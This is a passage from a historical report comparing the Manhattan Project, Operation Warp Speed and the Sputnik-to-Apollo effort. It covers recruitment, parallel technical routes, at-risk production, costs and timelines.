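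Los Alamos grew at a similar pace. Its planners expected about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff, but Hawkins and colleagues report that the working population doubled about every nine months, growing roughly eightfold between April 1943 and July 1945. The peak figure depends on who counts as staff. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, puts Los Alamos at a couple of thousand people at most, out of about 125,000 in the whole Manhattan Project. But according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a former Manhattan Project site at Oak Ridge, more than 1,800 soldiers from one technical unit were at Los Alamos by September 1945, and soldiers made up 42 percent of the workforce there at the height of the war effort. Those two figures imply a total of more than 4,000, so the lower estimate probably leaves out most of the soldiers.

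Housing limited how fast Los Alamos could hire. The first staff stayed at guest ranches around Santa Fe and drove to the site over a bad road, often in cars that broke down. By the summer of 1943 the new housing was full, and the laboratory had to run a lodge in a national monument 14 miles away for four months. Hawkins and colleagues write that housing constantly made it harder to recruit and keep staff. The Radiation Laboratory avoided most of this problem because it opened on a campus in a large city.

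### What made scientists free to move

Many scientists never had to move, because the NDRC preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. It often sent a problem to a laboratory that could already work on it. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, add that it did much of the work in university buildings to avoid disrupting the universities. Its contracts were meant to leave a university with neither a profit nor a loss, so they covered the direct cost of research and overheads, such as a share of the cost of buildings and administration. Paying overheads was new, and without it a university would have lost money on war work.

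Scientists who had to move usually took leave from their universities, so they had a job to return to. Los Alamos paid many scientists under a rule of "no loss no gain". Universities normally based salaries on a ten-month year, so the laboratory paid academics twelve-tenths of their old salary for a full year's work. A professor who had earned $3,000 would get $3,600. The laboratory paid others on a scale based on their degrees and how long they had held them.

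These rules made it easy to set a starting salary but caused resentment later. People from industry earned more than academics doing similar work, and skilled technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than young scientists. The laboratory proposed a system of raises in June 1943 but did not get approval until February 1944, and it could not promote anyone in the meantime. The Radiation Laboratory had similar trouble and introduced merit raises in 1942 to protect morale. Elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, officials sometimes met salary demands they considered unjustified, because they could not do without the scientists.

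A government that offers good salaries may still fail to attract scientists if it insists on managing them like soldiers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, at first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to serve as Army officers, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, agreed. Seidel, in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, describes how this nearly ruined recruitment. In January 1943 Bacher, Rabi and others told Oppenheimer that the laboratory would lose its scientific independence under military control. Groves compromised by keeping it civilian until at least January 1944. Bacher accepted, but submitted a resignation effective the day the laboratory became military. Groves never raised the matter again.

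### Draft deferments and security clearance

Wartime research depended heavily on men in their twenties, whom the Army also wanted. OSRD had a special office to help its contractors' employees obtain deferments. In the spring of 1944, the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded 50 men from the Radiation Laboratory. MIT's president, Karl Compton, complained to the War Department that the issue had become his best colleagues' main worry and pushed morale to a new low. Vannevar Bush and OSRD intervened and the laboratory kept the men, but evidently the threat of the draft alone could disrupt work.

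Los Alamos also could not tell draft officials what its employees did. In February 1944 the War Department banned deferments for men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. The Army drafted the laboratory's small group of highly trained employees below that age, then sent them back to work there as soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment.

The Army's Special Engineer Detachment, set up in May 1943 with 334 places, became a major source of staff for Los Alamos. In November 1943, when civilian scientists were very hard to find, the laboratory learned that it could have new graduates of the Army's college training program from the start of 1944. In May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment's members at the laboratory had college degrees, and several had doctorates. But the soldiers had military duties on top of long laboratory hours, and married men could not bring their wives, so some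 technicians whom the draft had taken from research returned to it on worse terms.

As the draft took male technicians, the Radiation Laboratory also hired and trained more women. By 1945 women made up 36 percent of its workforce, and about as many of them worked in clerical jobs as in technical jobs that men had usually held.

The speed of security clearance varied greatly. At the Boston lunch in 1940, recruits signed an agreement and learned about the project the same day. Los Alamos required formal clearance through an Army intelligence officer. Hawkins and colleagues call this process slow and cumbersome, especially in the first months, but do not say how many weeks it took. In September 1943, five months after the laboratory moved to the site, it got approval to supplement the process by having members vouch for one another's loyalty, so personal networks helped with clearance as well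 as recruitment.

Secrecy also caused the laboratory to lose people it had already cleared. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who came as Oppenheimer's deputy, left in the spring of 1943 because he disagreed with Groves's policy of restricting information between parts of the project. Until the fall of 1944, staff could not travel outside the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency.

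### Competition between programs

By the time Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos, the best physicists were already working on radar, plutonium and methods of separating uranium. In January 1943 he reported that only Bacher, a Cornell physicist on leave at the Radiation Laboratory, had agreed to come. Hans Bethe, who was also from Cornell and working on radar, joined too and became head of the theory division. Seidel reports that Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought. Rabi refused to leave radar but became a consultant. Lawrence would not release one of his Berkeley physicists, and Enrico Fermi's work in Chicago delayed his move until 1944. Felix Bloch came to Los Alamos but then left to work on radar.

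Teams whose own projects had ended were the easiest to recruit. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had been developing a way to separate uranium, but Lawrence had the work shut down in favor of his own method. The group, which Wilson compared to professional soldiers with nothing to do, agreed to go to Los Alamos together. No one had told Henry Smyth, their former leader at Princeton, about the move, and he complained to James Conant, the NDRC's chairman. From then on, Conant asked department heads and laboratory directors for their consent before Oppenheimer approached their staff.

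Moving whole groups also brought in equipment that their members could already run, which a register of individuals could not supply. Wilson's team went to Harvard to learn to run its cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and then took it apart for shipping. Groups from Wisconsin and Illinois brought three more accelerators. Hawkins and colleagues say that this let work at Los Alamos begin much earlier than it otherwise could have.

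Technicians and administrators were even harder to find than scientists. They also had war jobs, and they were often less interested in the project, so they had less reason to accept the isolation of Los Alamos. For the Manhattan Project as a whole, the government used compulsion where ordinary recruiting failed. The War Manpower Commission, which allocated civilian labor, forced other employers, over their protests, to release machinists and toolmakers. Employers also lent electricians for 90 days at a time. But each of these workers left a vacancy in another war program.

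### The limits of wartime training

Redeployment took weeks or months, far less time than training new researchers, because the recruits already had most of the knowledge they needed. The accelerator builders had to learn about radar, but they got their first echoes less than two months after the laboratory opened.

The Army's college program supplied Los Alamos with junior staff, and the Radiation Laboratory trained women for technical jobs, but neither could produce experienced physicists quickly. A short war therefore had to rely on researchers who were already experienced when it began, though newly trained staff could take over their routine work.

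Scientists who moved to war research had less time for teaching and civilian research. Most of the top physicists were involved in war research by October 1941, so physics departments must have felt the loss well before Pearl Harbor. The Radiation Laboratory alone drew staff from 69 academic institutions, and Compton had hesitated to host it because of the likely effect on MIT's campus. Most of its staff returned to academia after it closed in December 1945, so their universities had lost them for five years at most. The draft threatened a more lasting loss because it also took young men who might have become the next generation of researchers, and the professors' return alone could not make up for that.

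## Building factories before the science is settled: the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both pursued several technical routes at once and began production before the results were in. When Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos in early 1943, workers in Tennessee were already clearing land for the factories that would supply his laboratory, though nobody knew whether those factories would work. In 2020, Operation Warp Speed paid companies to produce vaccines that were still in trials. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb 34 months after General Groves took charge, and regulators authorized the first vaccine seven months after the government announced Warp Speed.

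### How parallel routes improve the odds

Suppose that a government needs a new product within two years and that four untried technologies might provide it. Each has a 40 percent chance of working in time and costs $1 billion to pursue. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n routes works in time is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ.

The routes may also share a weakness, such as a theory that turns out to be wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw that ruins all of them, and that without it each route has a 50 percent chance of working. A single route still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of n routes works becomes P = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

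| Routes | Cost | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | $2 billion | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | $3 billion | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | $4 billion | 87% | 75% |

The fourth independent route costs $1 billion, the same as the first, but adds less than 9 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 40 for the first. It is worth funding only if having the product on time is worth more than about $11.6 billion. With the shared weakness, the fourth route adds 5 points, which raises the threshold to $20 billion, and no number of routes can raise the chance of success above 80 percent. Trying the routes one after another would be cheaper, because the government could stop at the first success, but each failure would take up time.

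At-risk production saves time at a later stage. Suppose a government is testing four technologies, the tests take 6 months, and a factory for any one of them takes 9 months to build and costs $500 million. If the government waits for the results, it builds one factory and finishes it after 15 months. If it starts all four factories on the first day, the one it needs is ready 6 months sooner, but it may spend up to $1.5 billion on factories it never uses.

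### From Einstein's letter to the Trinity test

Chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to Roosevelt that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), puts the government's first outlay at $6,000, in February 1940.

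| Start event | Date | Months to the Trinity test, July 16, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter (warning) | August 1939 | 71 |
| Roosevelt tells Bush to press ahead (decision) | October 9, 1941 | 45 |
| Groves takes command (organization) | September 17, 1942 | 34 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants (money) | December 28, 1942 | 31 |

Even Roosevelt's October 1941 decision covered only research. He told Vannevar Bush to move as quickly as possible but to get his approval before starting production. That approval took another 14 months.

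Some of the 26 months between the letter and Roosevelt's decision were probably avoidable. In the summer of 1941, American reviewers still could not promise Bush any military use for uranium in the near future. In Britain, the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch had been working on the theory of a bomb since 1940, and by July 1941 the MAUD Committee had turned such work into a specific plan. It estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Bush had barred foreign-born scientists from the American committee, which probably hindered its work. But part of the delay was scientific. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley did not identify plutonium, the other possible bomb material, until February 1941, so work on a plutonium plant could not have started in 1940, even with more money.

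The project already had a large head start when Groves took command. He inherited the British plan, 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore stored on Staten Island, and Ernest Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory, which had already converted a particle accelerator to separate uranium. Gross and Sampat count roughly 100 research contracts on atomic fission under Bush's agencies. The 34 months are therefore the time it took to build the plants and the weapon. The lead time from the discovery of fission was about 79 months.

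The early forecasts were too optimistic. The MAUD Committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, but it took four. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that one was possible in 1944. By December 1942, after engineers from DuPont had examined the plans, he expected bombs in the first half of 1945, which was about two weeks too early.

### Choosing between uranium and plutonium

An atomic bomb needs material in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Uranium-235 works, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is hard to separate out because it is chemically identical and only slightly heavier. Plutonium also works. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can separate it from uranium, but in early 1942 nobody had built a working reactor.

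In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering four routes:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium pass through slightly more easily.
- The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outward.
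- A reactor makes plutonium.

The scientists could not tell which of the four methods would work best, so they recommended pushing all of them toward full production. That November the project's leaders canceled the centrifuge because Westinghouse's test model kept failing from vibration. They decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first, although DuPont later insisted on a pilot reactor for plutonium.

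On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day, at a power of half a watt.

### The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford

The Army put the uranium plants and the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the main plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The dates below come mainly from Gosling.

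| Plant | Construction began | Early result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 pilot reactor, Oak Ridge | February 1943 | Chain reaction, November 4, 1943 | 9 |
| Y-12 electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | February 18, 1943 | About 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, end of February 1944 | 12 |
| K-25 gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | September 1943 (main building) | Most start-up problems solved, March 1945 | 18 |
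| B Reactor, Hanford | August 27, 1943 | Chain reaction, late September 1944 | 13 |
| B Reactor and chemical plant, Hanford | August 27, 1943 | First plutonium reaches Los Alamos, February 2, 1945 | 17 |

In January 1943, Groves demanded that the first racetrack at Y-12, an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks, start running by July, although engineers were still changing the design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make the magnet coils. When operators started the first racetrack that fall, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the racetrack down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

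A pilot plant might have revealed these faults at a smaller scale. But the pilot reactor at X-10 took nine months to build, so skipping the pilot stage at Y-12 may well have saved time despite the breakdowns.

K-25 was an even larger gamble because nobody could make a suitable barrier when construction began. The barriers needed millions of microscopic holes per square inch and had to resist a corrosive gas. In late summer 1943 the project lowered the plant's goal from fully enriched uranium to partly enriched uranium that Y-12 could finish enriching. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

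The Manhattan Project turned to thermal diffusion, a method that the government's uranium committee had rejected in 1940. Liquid uranium hexafluoride sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter uranium gathers near the hot wall and rises. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on the method for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into Y-12. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build S-50, a plant with 2,142 columns, about 20 times as many as Abelson had. K-25's nearly finished power station could supply the steam. S-50 was making small amounts of enriched uranium that winter, and workers completed the plant by about March 1945.

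The three methods began as rivals but became parts of one process, with S-50 and K-25 supplying partly enriched uranium for Y-12 to finish. Together, three disappointing routes at Oak Ridge produced enough material for a bomb. The formula in the probability example therefore understates the value of building all three, because it treats each route as either working or failing.

Hanford's first reactor nearly failed as well. It started up in the early hours of September 27, 1944, then lost power and stopped the next evening. Xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could produce them. DuPont had installed many more fuel tubes than the scientists thought necessary, and some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Filling the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. The reactor reached full production in February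 1945, according to the National Park Service.

The plants also took a long time to ramp up. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, enough uranium and plutonium for bombs was available by mid-1945. Y-12 had therefore taken a year to deliver its first enriched uranium and well over another year to help produce enough for a weapon.

### The plutonium redesign of 1944

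A bomb must bring its pieces of uranium or plutonium together before stray neutrons set off the chain reaction. Los Alamos first planned to do this with a gun that would fire one piece into another. But plutonium left in a reactor can absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases more neutrons. In a gun, these neutrons would cause the plutonium to start reacting and melt before the pieces met.

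Seaborg had warned of this problem, and measurements on plutonium from X-10 confirmed it. On July 17, 1944, the project abandoned the plutonium gun. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete by then, and its plutonium could now be used only in an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides.

Implosion had begun as a backup that Seth Neddermeyer tested at low priority while most of the weapon designers worked on guns. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less plutonium, and Oppenheimer assigned more people to it. After the gun failed, he reorganized the laboratory around implosion, with one new division to design the bomb and another to develop its explosives. The laboratory approved a design in March 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 364 days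 after giving up the gun.

This schedule depended heavily on the pilot reactor, X-10, which began supplying plutonium to Los Alamos in the spring of 1944. Hanford delivered none until the following February. Without X-10, the scientists might have confirmed the problem most of a year later and not had a plutonium bomb ready before the war ended.

The uranium bomb kept the gun design, and its designers were confident enough in it to skip a full test. It destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later. The project would still have had the uranium bomb if implosion had failed, as looked likely in the summer of 1944.

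### Workers and costs

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the peak workforce at 125,310 in June 1944 and estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. The total was so much higher than the peak because workers kept leaving and had to be replaced. Turnover among construction workers averaged 17 percent a month at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford. At Hanford's rate, contractors had to replace the equivalent of the entire construction workforce every five months.

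The table groups the costs listed in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which run through December 1945 and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Item | Cost (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 | $512 | 27.1% |
| Y-12 | $478 | 25.3% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge, including S-50 and the X-10 laboratory | $199 | 10.5% |
| Hanford | $390 | 20.6% |
| Los Alamos | $74 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | $70 | 3.7% |
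| Special materials, heavy water plants and overhead | $167 | 8.9% |
| Total | $1,890 | 100% |

More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. Some of the smaller items were insurance against technical failure. The project spent $27 million on plants for heavy water, which could have replaced graphite in the reactors if graphite had failed, and $16 million on S-50.

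Figures from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, which a reader posted below Wellerstein's article, show how much the government spent before it knew the outcome. Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $68 million that November, doubling about every two months. By the end of August 1944, total spending had reached $992 million, 58 percent of the project's spending through July 1945. At that point, Y-12 was still falling short, K-25 had no satisfactory barrier, no Hanford reactor had run, and Los Alamos had just abandoned its plutonium bomb design.

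### Warp Speed's vaccine portfolio

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, as a partnership between its health and defense departments. Its scientific head was Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive. In a *Science* article that 1619 Education reprints, he recalls that he first asked senior officials whether anyone would interfere with the program and whether it was "empowered 100%". He says he got the answer he needed, and the president announced his appointment four days later. Donald Nelson needed similar backing in 1942 but never fully got it.

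*Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020) describes a plan for eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms. A platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease. Having two vaccines on the same platform gives some protection if one company fails, but much less if the platform itself has a flaw. Such a flaw is the shared weakness in the probability example.

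To qualify for Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine had to have strong early data and a chance of entering large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The program announced six vaccines on three platforms. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, gives their status in January 2021.

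| Companies | Platform | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA, which carries instructions for making a virus protein | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus that carries the instructions | In phase 3 trials |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | In phase 3 trials |
| Novavax | Purified virus protein | In phase 3 trials |
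| Sanofi and GSK | Purified virus protein | Not yet in phase 3 trials |

Only the protein platform had previously produced a licensed vaccine. If Operation Warp Speed had backed only proven technology, it would have had no authorized vaccine at the end of January 2021.

### Overlapping trials and early production

Companies normally test a vaccine's safety in a small phase 1 trial, look for evidence that it works in a medium-sized phase 2 trial, and then run a large phase 3 trial. Two companies told GAO that they usually proceed step by step partly to limit their losses, because each phase is expensive, especially the last ones. When a government shares the financial risk, companies have much less reason to wait.

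Under Warp Speed, every company that reached phase 3 started it before completing phase 1. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials.

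The overlaps had drawbacks. To save time, one company did not look for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed, which also meant fewer doses from each batch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its first emergency authorizations on a median of about two months of safety data after the second dose, whereas a full license typically requires at least six months. The companies still ran the large trials, which showed that both mRNA vaccines were about 95 percent effective.

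The companies started large-scale production while the trials were under way. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Much of the money bought doses in advance, which the government would have had to throw away if the vaccine failed. About $8.8 billion went through agreements whose terms the parties could negotiate for each project, rather than through standard procurement contracts.

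The departments also used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine makers. This was a tiny number compared with 1942, so a high rating still moved an order ahead of others. Ratings do not add to supply, so the program also paid to expand production of inputs such as glass vials and the liquid in which manufacturers grow cells.

### Doses promised and doses delivered

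The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 11, 2020, 210 days after the announcement of Warp Speed, and Americans received their first shots on December 14. Production fell much further behind the early promises.

| Promise or result | Doses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Slaoui's prediction in May 2020 | "A few hundred million" | End of 2020 |
| Slaoui and Hepburn's aim in August 2020 | 300 million | First half of 2021 |
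| Pfizer's and Moderna's contracts | 200 million | March 31, 2021 |
| Actual doses released to the government | 63.7 million | January 31, 2021 |

The biotechnology news service BioCentury judged Slaoui's prediction about ten times too high, which implies that companies delivered only tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020. A month later, the total was still only about a fifth of 300 million. To meet their contracts, Pfizer and Moderna would have to release another 136 million doses in two months. The required monthly rate, 68 million doses, was more than their entire output up to then.

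At-risk production built up some stock of the other vaccines, but companies could not release it until the FDA authorized those vaccines. The program had reduced the risk of having no vaccine, but it could not ensure that the first vaccines to succeed would have the most factory space.

GAO found several bottlenecks in manufacturing. Most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use before the pandemic, so companies had to build more or stop making something else. There were too few plants for "fill-finish", the sterile filling and sealing of vials and syringes. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week, and it had trouble getting reagents, certain chemicals and the disposable bags that line its production tanks. Some countries restricted exports.

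Skilled staff were scarce too. One plant struggled to fill management jobs, and the program asked for 16 Defense Department employees to work in quality control at two sites until the manufacturers could hire their own. It also helped foreign technicians get visas quickly so they could install and certify equipment made overseas. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw plant expansions, including two new production suites at one site. But a vaccine plant generally has to increase output gradually, even when money is available and the need is urgent.

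### How much of Warp Speed's record was a head start?

Vaccine research began in January 2020, and the first clinical trials started by the end of March, at least six weeks before the government announced Warp Speed. Authorization came about 11 months after scientists sequenced the virus's genes in January. Skeptics had pointed out in May 2020 that nobody had ever discovered, tested, manufactured and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years.

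The companies also had earlier research to build on in January. Work on the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already drawn attention to the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells, and all six vaccines targeted it. Scientists had also been developing mRNA vaccines for years. All six companies told GAO that earlier work on their platforms supported steps they would normally have to repeat for each vaccine. One had already done more than ten animal safety studies on its platform, and Janssen had used its platform for an Ebola vaccine.

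The government's contribution is easier to see in production than in the date of the first authorization. Pfizer paid for its own development and took only an advance order from Warp Speed, so its vaccine might have been ready at about the same time without the program. However, the guaranteed customer made it safer for Pfizer to expand production early. Public money paid for the other companies' trials and factories, which they would probably have started later or on a smaller scale without it. A program with the same money and powers would need far longer than seven months to develop a vaccine if nobody had a suitable platform or knew which part of the virus to target.

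## From Sputnik to the Moon landing, 1957–1969

The first American satellite depended even more on earlier work than the COVID-19 vaccines did. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and the US Army put Explorer 1 into orbit 17 weeks later, on January 31, 1958, using a type of rocket that had first flown in 1956. The Moon landing came just over eight years after President Kennedy proposed it, although work on the rocket's largest engine had begun well before his proposal.

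### The satellite the Army was not allowed to launch

In 1954 Wernher von Braun, the German engineer behind the V-2 missile, proposed launching a satellite on the Army's Redstone missile. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which built the upper stages, his team hoped to reach orbit in September 1956 at the earliest. But in August 1955 a Defense Department committee voted five to two for the Navy's Vanguard project. President Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look civilian and scientific, and the Redstone was a weapon. The department then barred the Army from launching satellites.

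The Army could keep developing the rocket because it needed one to test heat shields for missile warheads. In September 1956 a version almost identical to the proposed satellite launcher climbed 1,098 kilometers, with sand instead of fuel in its fourth stage. In April 1957 the Army offered to launch a satellite within five months, which would have been just before Sputnik, but the Defense Department refused. General John Medaris, von Braun's superior, had two rockets stored so they could be ready quickly. He also set aside spare upper stages, supposedly to test how long they would last in storage.

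By JPL's account, the Army received permission to prepare a launch on November 8, the day after Eisenhower's television address. The 119 days between Sputnik and Explorer 1 therefore included 35 before permission and 84 after it. Some work began before permission came, because Medaris had secretly told von Braun to start taking rockets out of storage. A history of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency by Richard J. Barber Associates dates Eisenhower's order to prepare the Redstone a month earlier, to October 8. NASA's *Story of Explorer 1* implies that the Pentagon turned to the Army only after Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on December 6, but by both other accounts the Army was already at work before the explosion.

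The satellite needed more work than the rocket. JPL had it assembled and tested by January 11, about two months after the assignment. The physicist James Van Allen had designed its main instrument, a radiation detector, to fit either the Navy's satellite or the Army's, and JPL already had a suitable radio transmitter. To save time, the engineers left out a tape recorder that Van Allen wanted. The team had promised to be ready within 90 days, and Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Explorer 1* says it met that deadline because it had prepared in advance.

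The 17 weeks thus measure how long the United States took to reverse a policy and prepare stored equipment. They are a poor guide to how quickly it could match Soviet rockets. Explorer 1 weighed 8.4 kilograms without its last rocket motor, about a tenth as much as Sputnik. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, put the American lag in rocket power at four years or more, compared with the four months between the two launches.

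### New agencies and an education law

Setting up new institutions took between one month and one year.

| Result | Date | Months after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower announces a science adviser | November 7, 1957 | 1 |
| Explorer 1 reaches orbit | January 31, 1958 | 4 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) founded | February 7, 1958 | 4 |
| Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA | July 29, 1958 | 10 |
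| National Defense Education Act becomes law | September 2, 1958 | 11 |
| NASA opens | October 1, 1958 | 12 |
| Von Braun's staff transfer to NASA | July 1960 | 33 |

ARPA was set up quickly because it did not need a new law. Neil McElroy, who became secretary of defense five days after Sputnik, wanted one agency to develop advanced weapons and space systems for all the services. Some scientists suggested a new Manhattan Project, but McElroy considered that infeasible in peacetime. On November 6 he asked the Pentagon's chief lawyer whether he could set up the agency himself. The lawyer replied that he could, and that the agency could use the services' existing money and contracting offices.

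The Army, Navy and Air Force opposed the plan, which threatened their budgets and their control of future weapons. Richard J. Barber Associates think McElroy's great advantage was that Eisenhower was tired of the services' rivalry. McElroy founded ARPA 13 weeks after consulting his lawyer. According to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*, the agency began with space technology, missile defense and solid rocket fuels.

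Creating NASA required an act of Congress. The administration submitted a bill six months after Sputnik, the bill became law three and a half months later, and the agency opened two months after that. It could open so soon because it absorbed an existing organization, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. According to NASA, the assets transferred on the first day included three research laboratories, two small test sites, 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million.

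JPL followed in December 1958, but the Army kept von Braun's team longer. NASA asked for about half of his division in late 1958 and secured the whole division, along with its Saturn rocket project, a year later. More than 4,000 people moved to NASA's payroll in July 1960. NASA had opened within a year of Sputnik, but it did not acquire the staff who would build its Moon rocket until almost three years after the satellite's launch.

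### Kennedy's deadline

On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

| Event | Date | Months after the speech |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Saturn I, a smaller rocket | October 1961 | 5 |
| NASA selects Boeing to build the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket | December 1961 | 7 |
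| NASA chooses the landing method | July 1962 | 14 |
| NASA selects Grumman to build the lander | November 1962 | 17 |
| Fire kills three astronauts | January 1967 | 68 |
| First Saturn V flight | November 1967 | 77 |
| First Apollo flight with a crew | October 1968 | 89 |
| Moon landing | July 20, 1969 | 98 |

NASA considered three main ways to reach the Moon. One enormous rocket could send a ship that would land whole and fly home. Smaller rockets could carry the parts of such a ship into Earth orbit, where the crew would join them together. Or a single rocket could send a main ship and a small lander, and only the lander would go down to the surface. NASA chose the third method because it saved so much weight that one Saturn V could launch everything. The drawback was that the two craft had to meet again in orbit around the Moon, where nobody could help if something failed.

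Work on the Saturn V could start before this choice, since the rocket was also suitable for assembling a ship in Earth orbit. Work on the lander had to wait, because only the chosen method required such a small separate craft. The lander first carried astronauts in March 1969, four months before the Moon landing.

NASA also saved time in testing. Engineers usually flew a new rocket's lower stage first and added working upper stages on later flights. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program, decided in 1963 to test all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first flight. The third Saturn V was the first to carry astronauts, and the sixth launched the first Moon landing mission. One failure could have destroyed a complete rocket, but the engineers had tested the stages extensively on the ground.

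The Apollo 1 fire broke out during a launch rehearsal on January 27, 1967. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. The first crewed Apollo flight slipped 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968.

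The fire probably delayed the landing by much less. The Saturn V first flew ten months after the fire, and the lander made its first test flight, without a crew, in January 1968. Even with a safe cabin in early 1967, NASA would have had to wait for both. The cabin's redesign largely overlapped with other work that was also late.

### Engines and rockets begun before 1961

Apollo's most valuable head start was the F-1 engine. The Saturn V's first stage had five of them, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The Air Force had begun studying such an engine in 1955, and NASA hired Rocketdyne to develop it in January 1959, 28 months before Kennedy's speech. Even so, the engine was nearly late. In 1962 unstable burning destroyed one on the test stand, and engineers spent more than two years finding a design in which the flame would steady itself. They tested each design by setting off small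 bombs inside the running engine.

The first Saturn V flew 106 months after the F-1 contract. If NASA had started the engine on the day of Kennedy's speech and taken just as long, the rocket would have first flown in March 1970, after his end-of-decade deadline. The Moon landing came 20 months after the first flight, and the same gap would have put it in November 1971. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the F-1 was not the only part that took years and the Apollo budget could have sped up the engine's early development. But the deadline would have been very hard to meet without the engine work done before the speech.

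The Saturn rockets also had an early start. DARPA notes that ARPA funded a launch vehicle program under von Braun in 1958 and later handed it to NASA. His team flew the first Saturn I five months after Kennedy spoke, too soon for a new design. NASA had sent its first astronaut, Alan Shepard, on a 15-minute flight three weeks before the speech. Kennedy's decision gave a deadline and a great deal of money to a program that had engines, rockets and a trained organization but no approved plan for a landing.

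### Money and workforce

The table gives figures from Van Nimmen and colleagues for all of NASA, including its science and aviation programs. Apollo was never more than 60 percent of the agency's work. Fiscal years then began on July 1 of the previous calendar year. The employment figures are estimates for June 30 and include contractors' employees.

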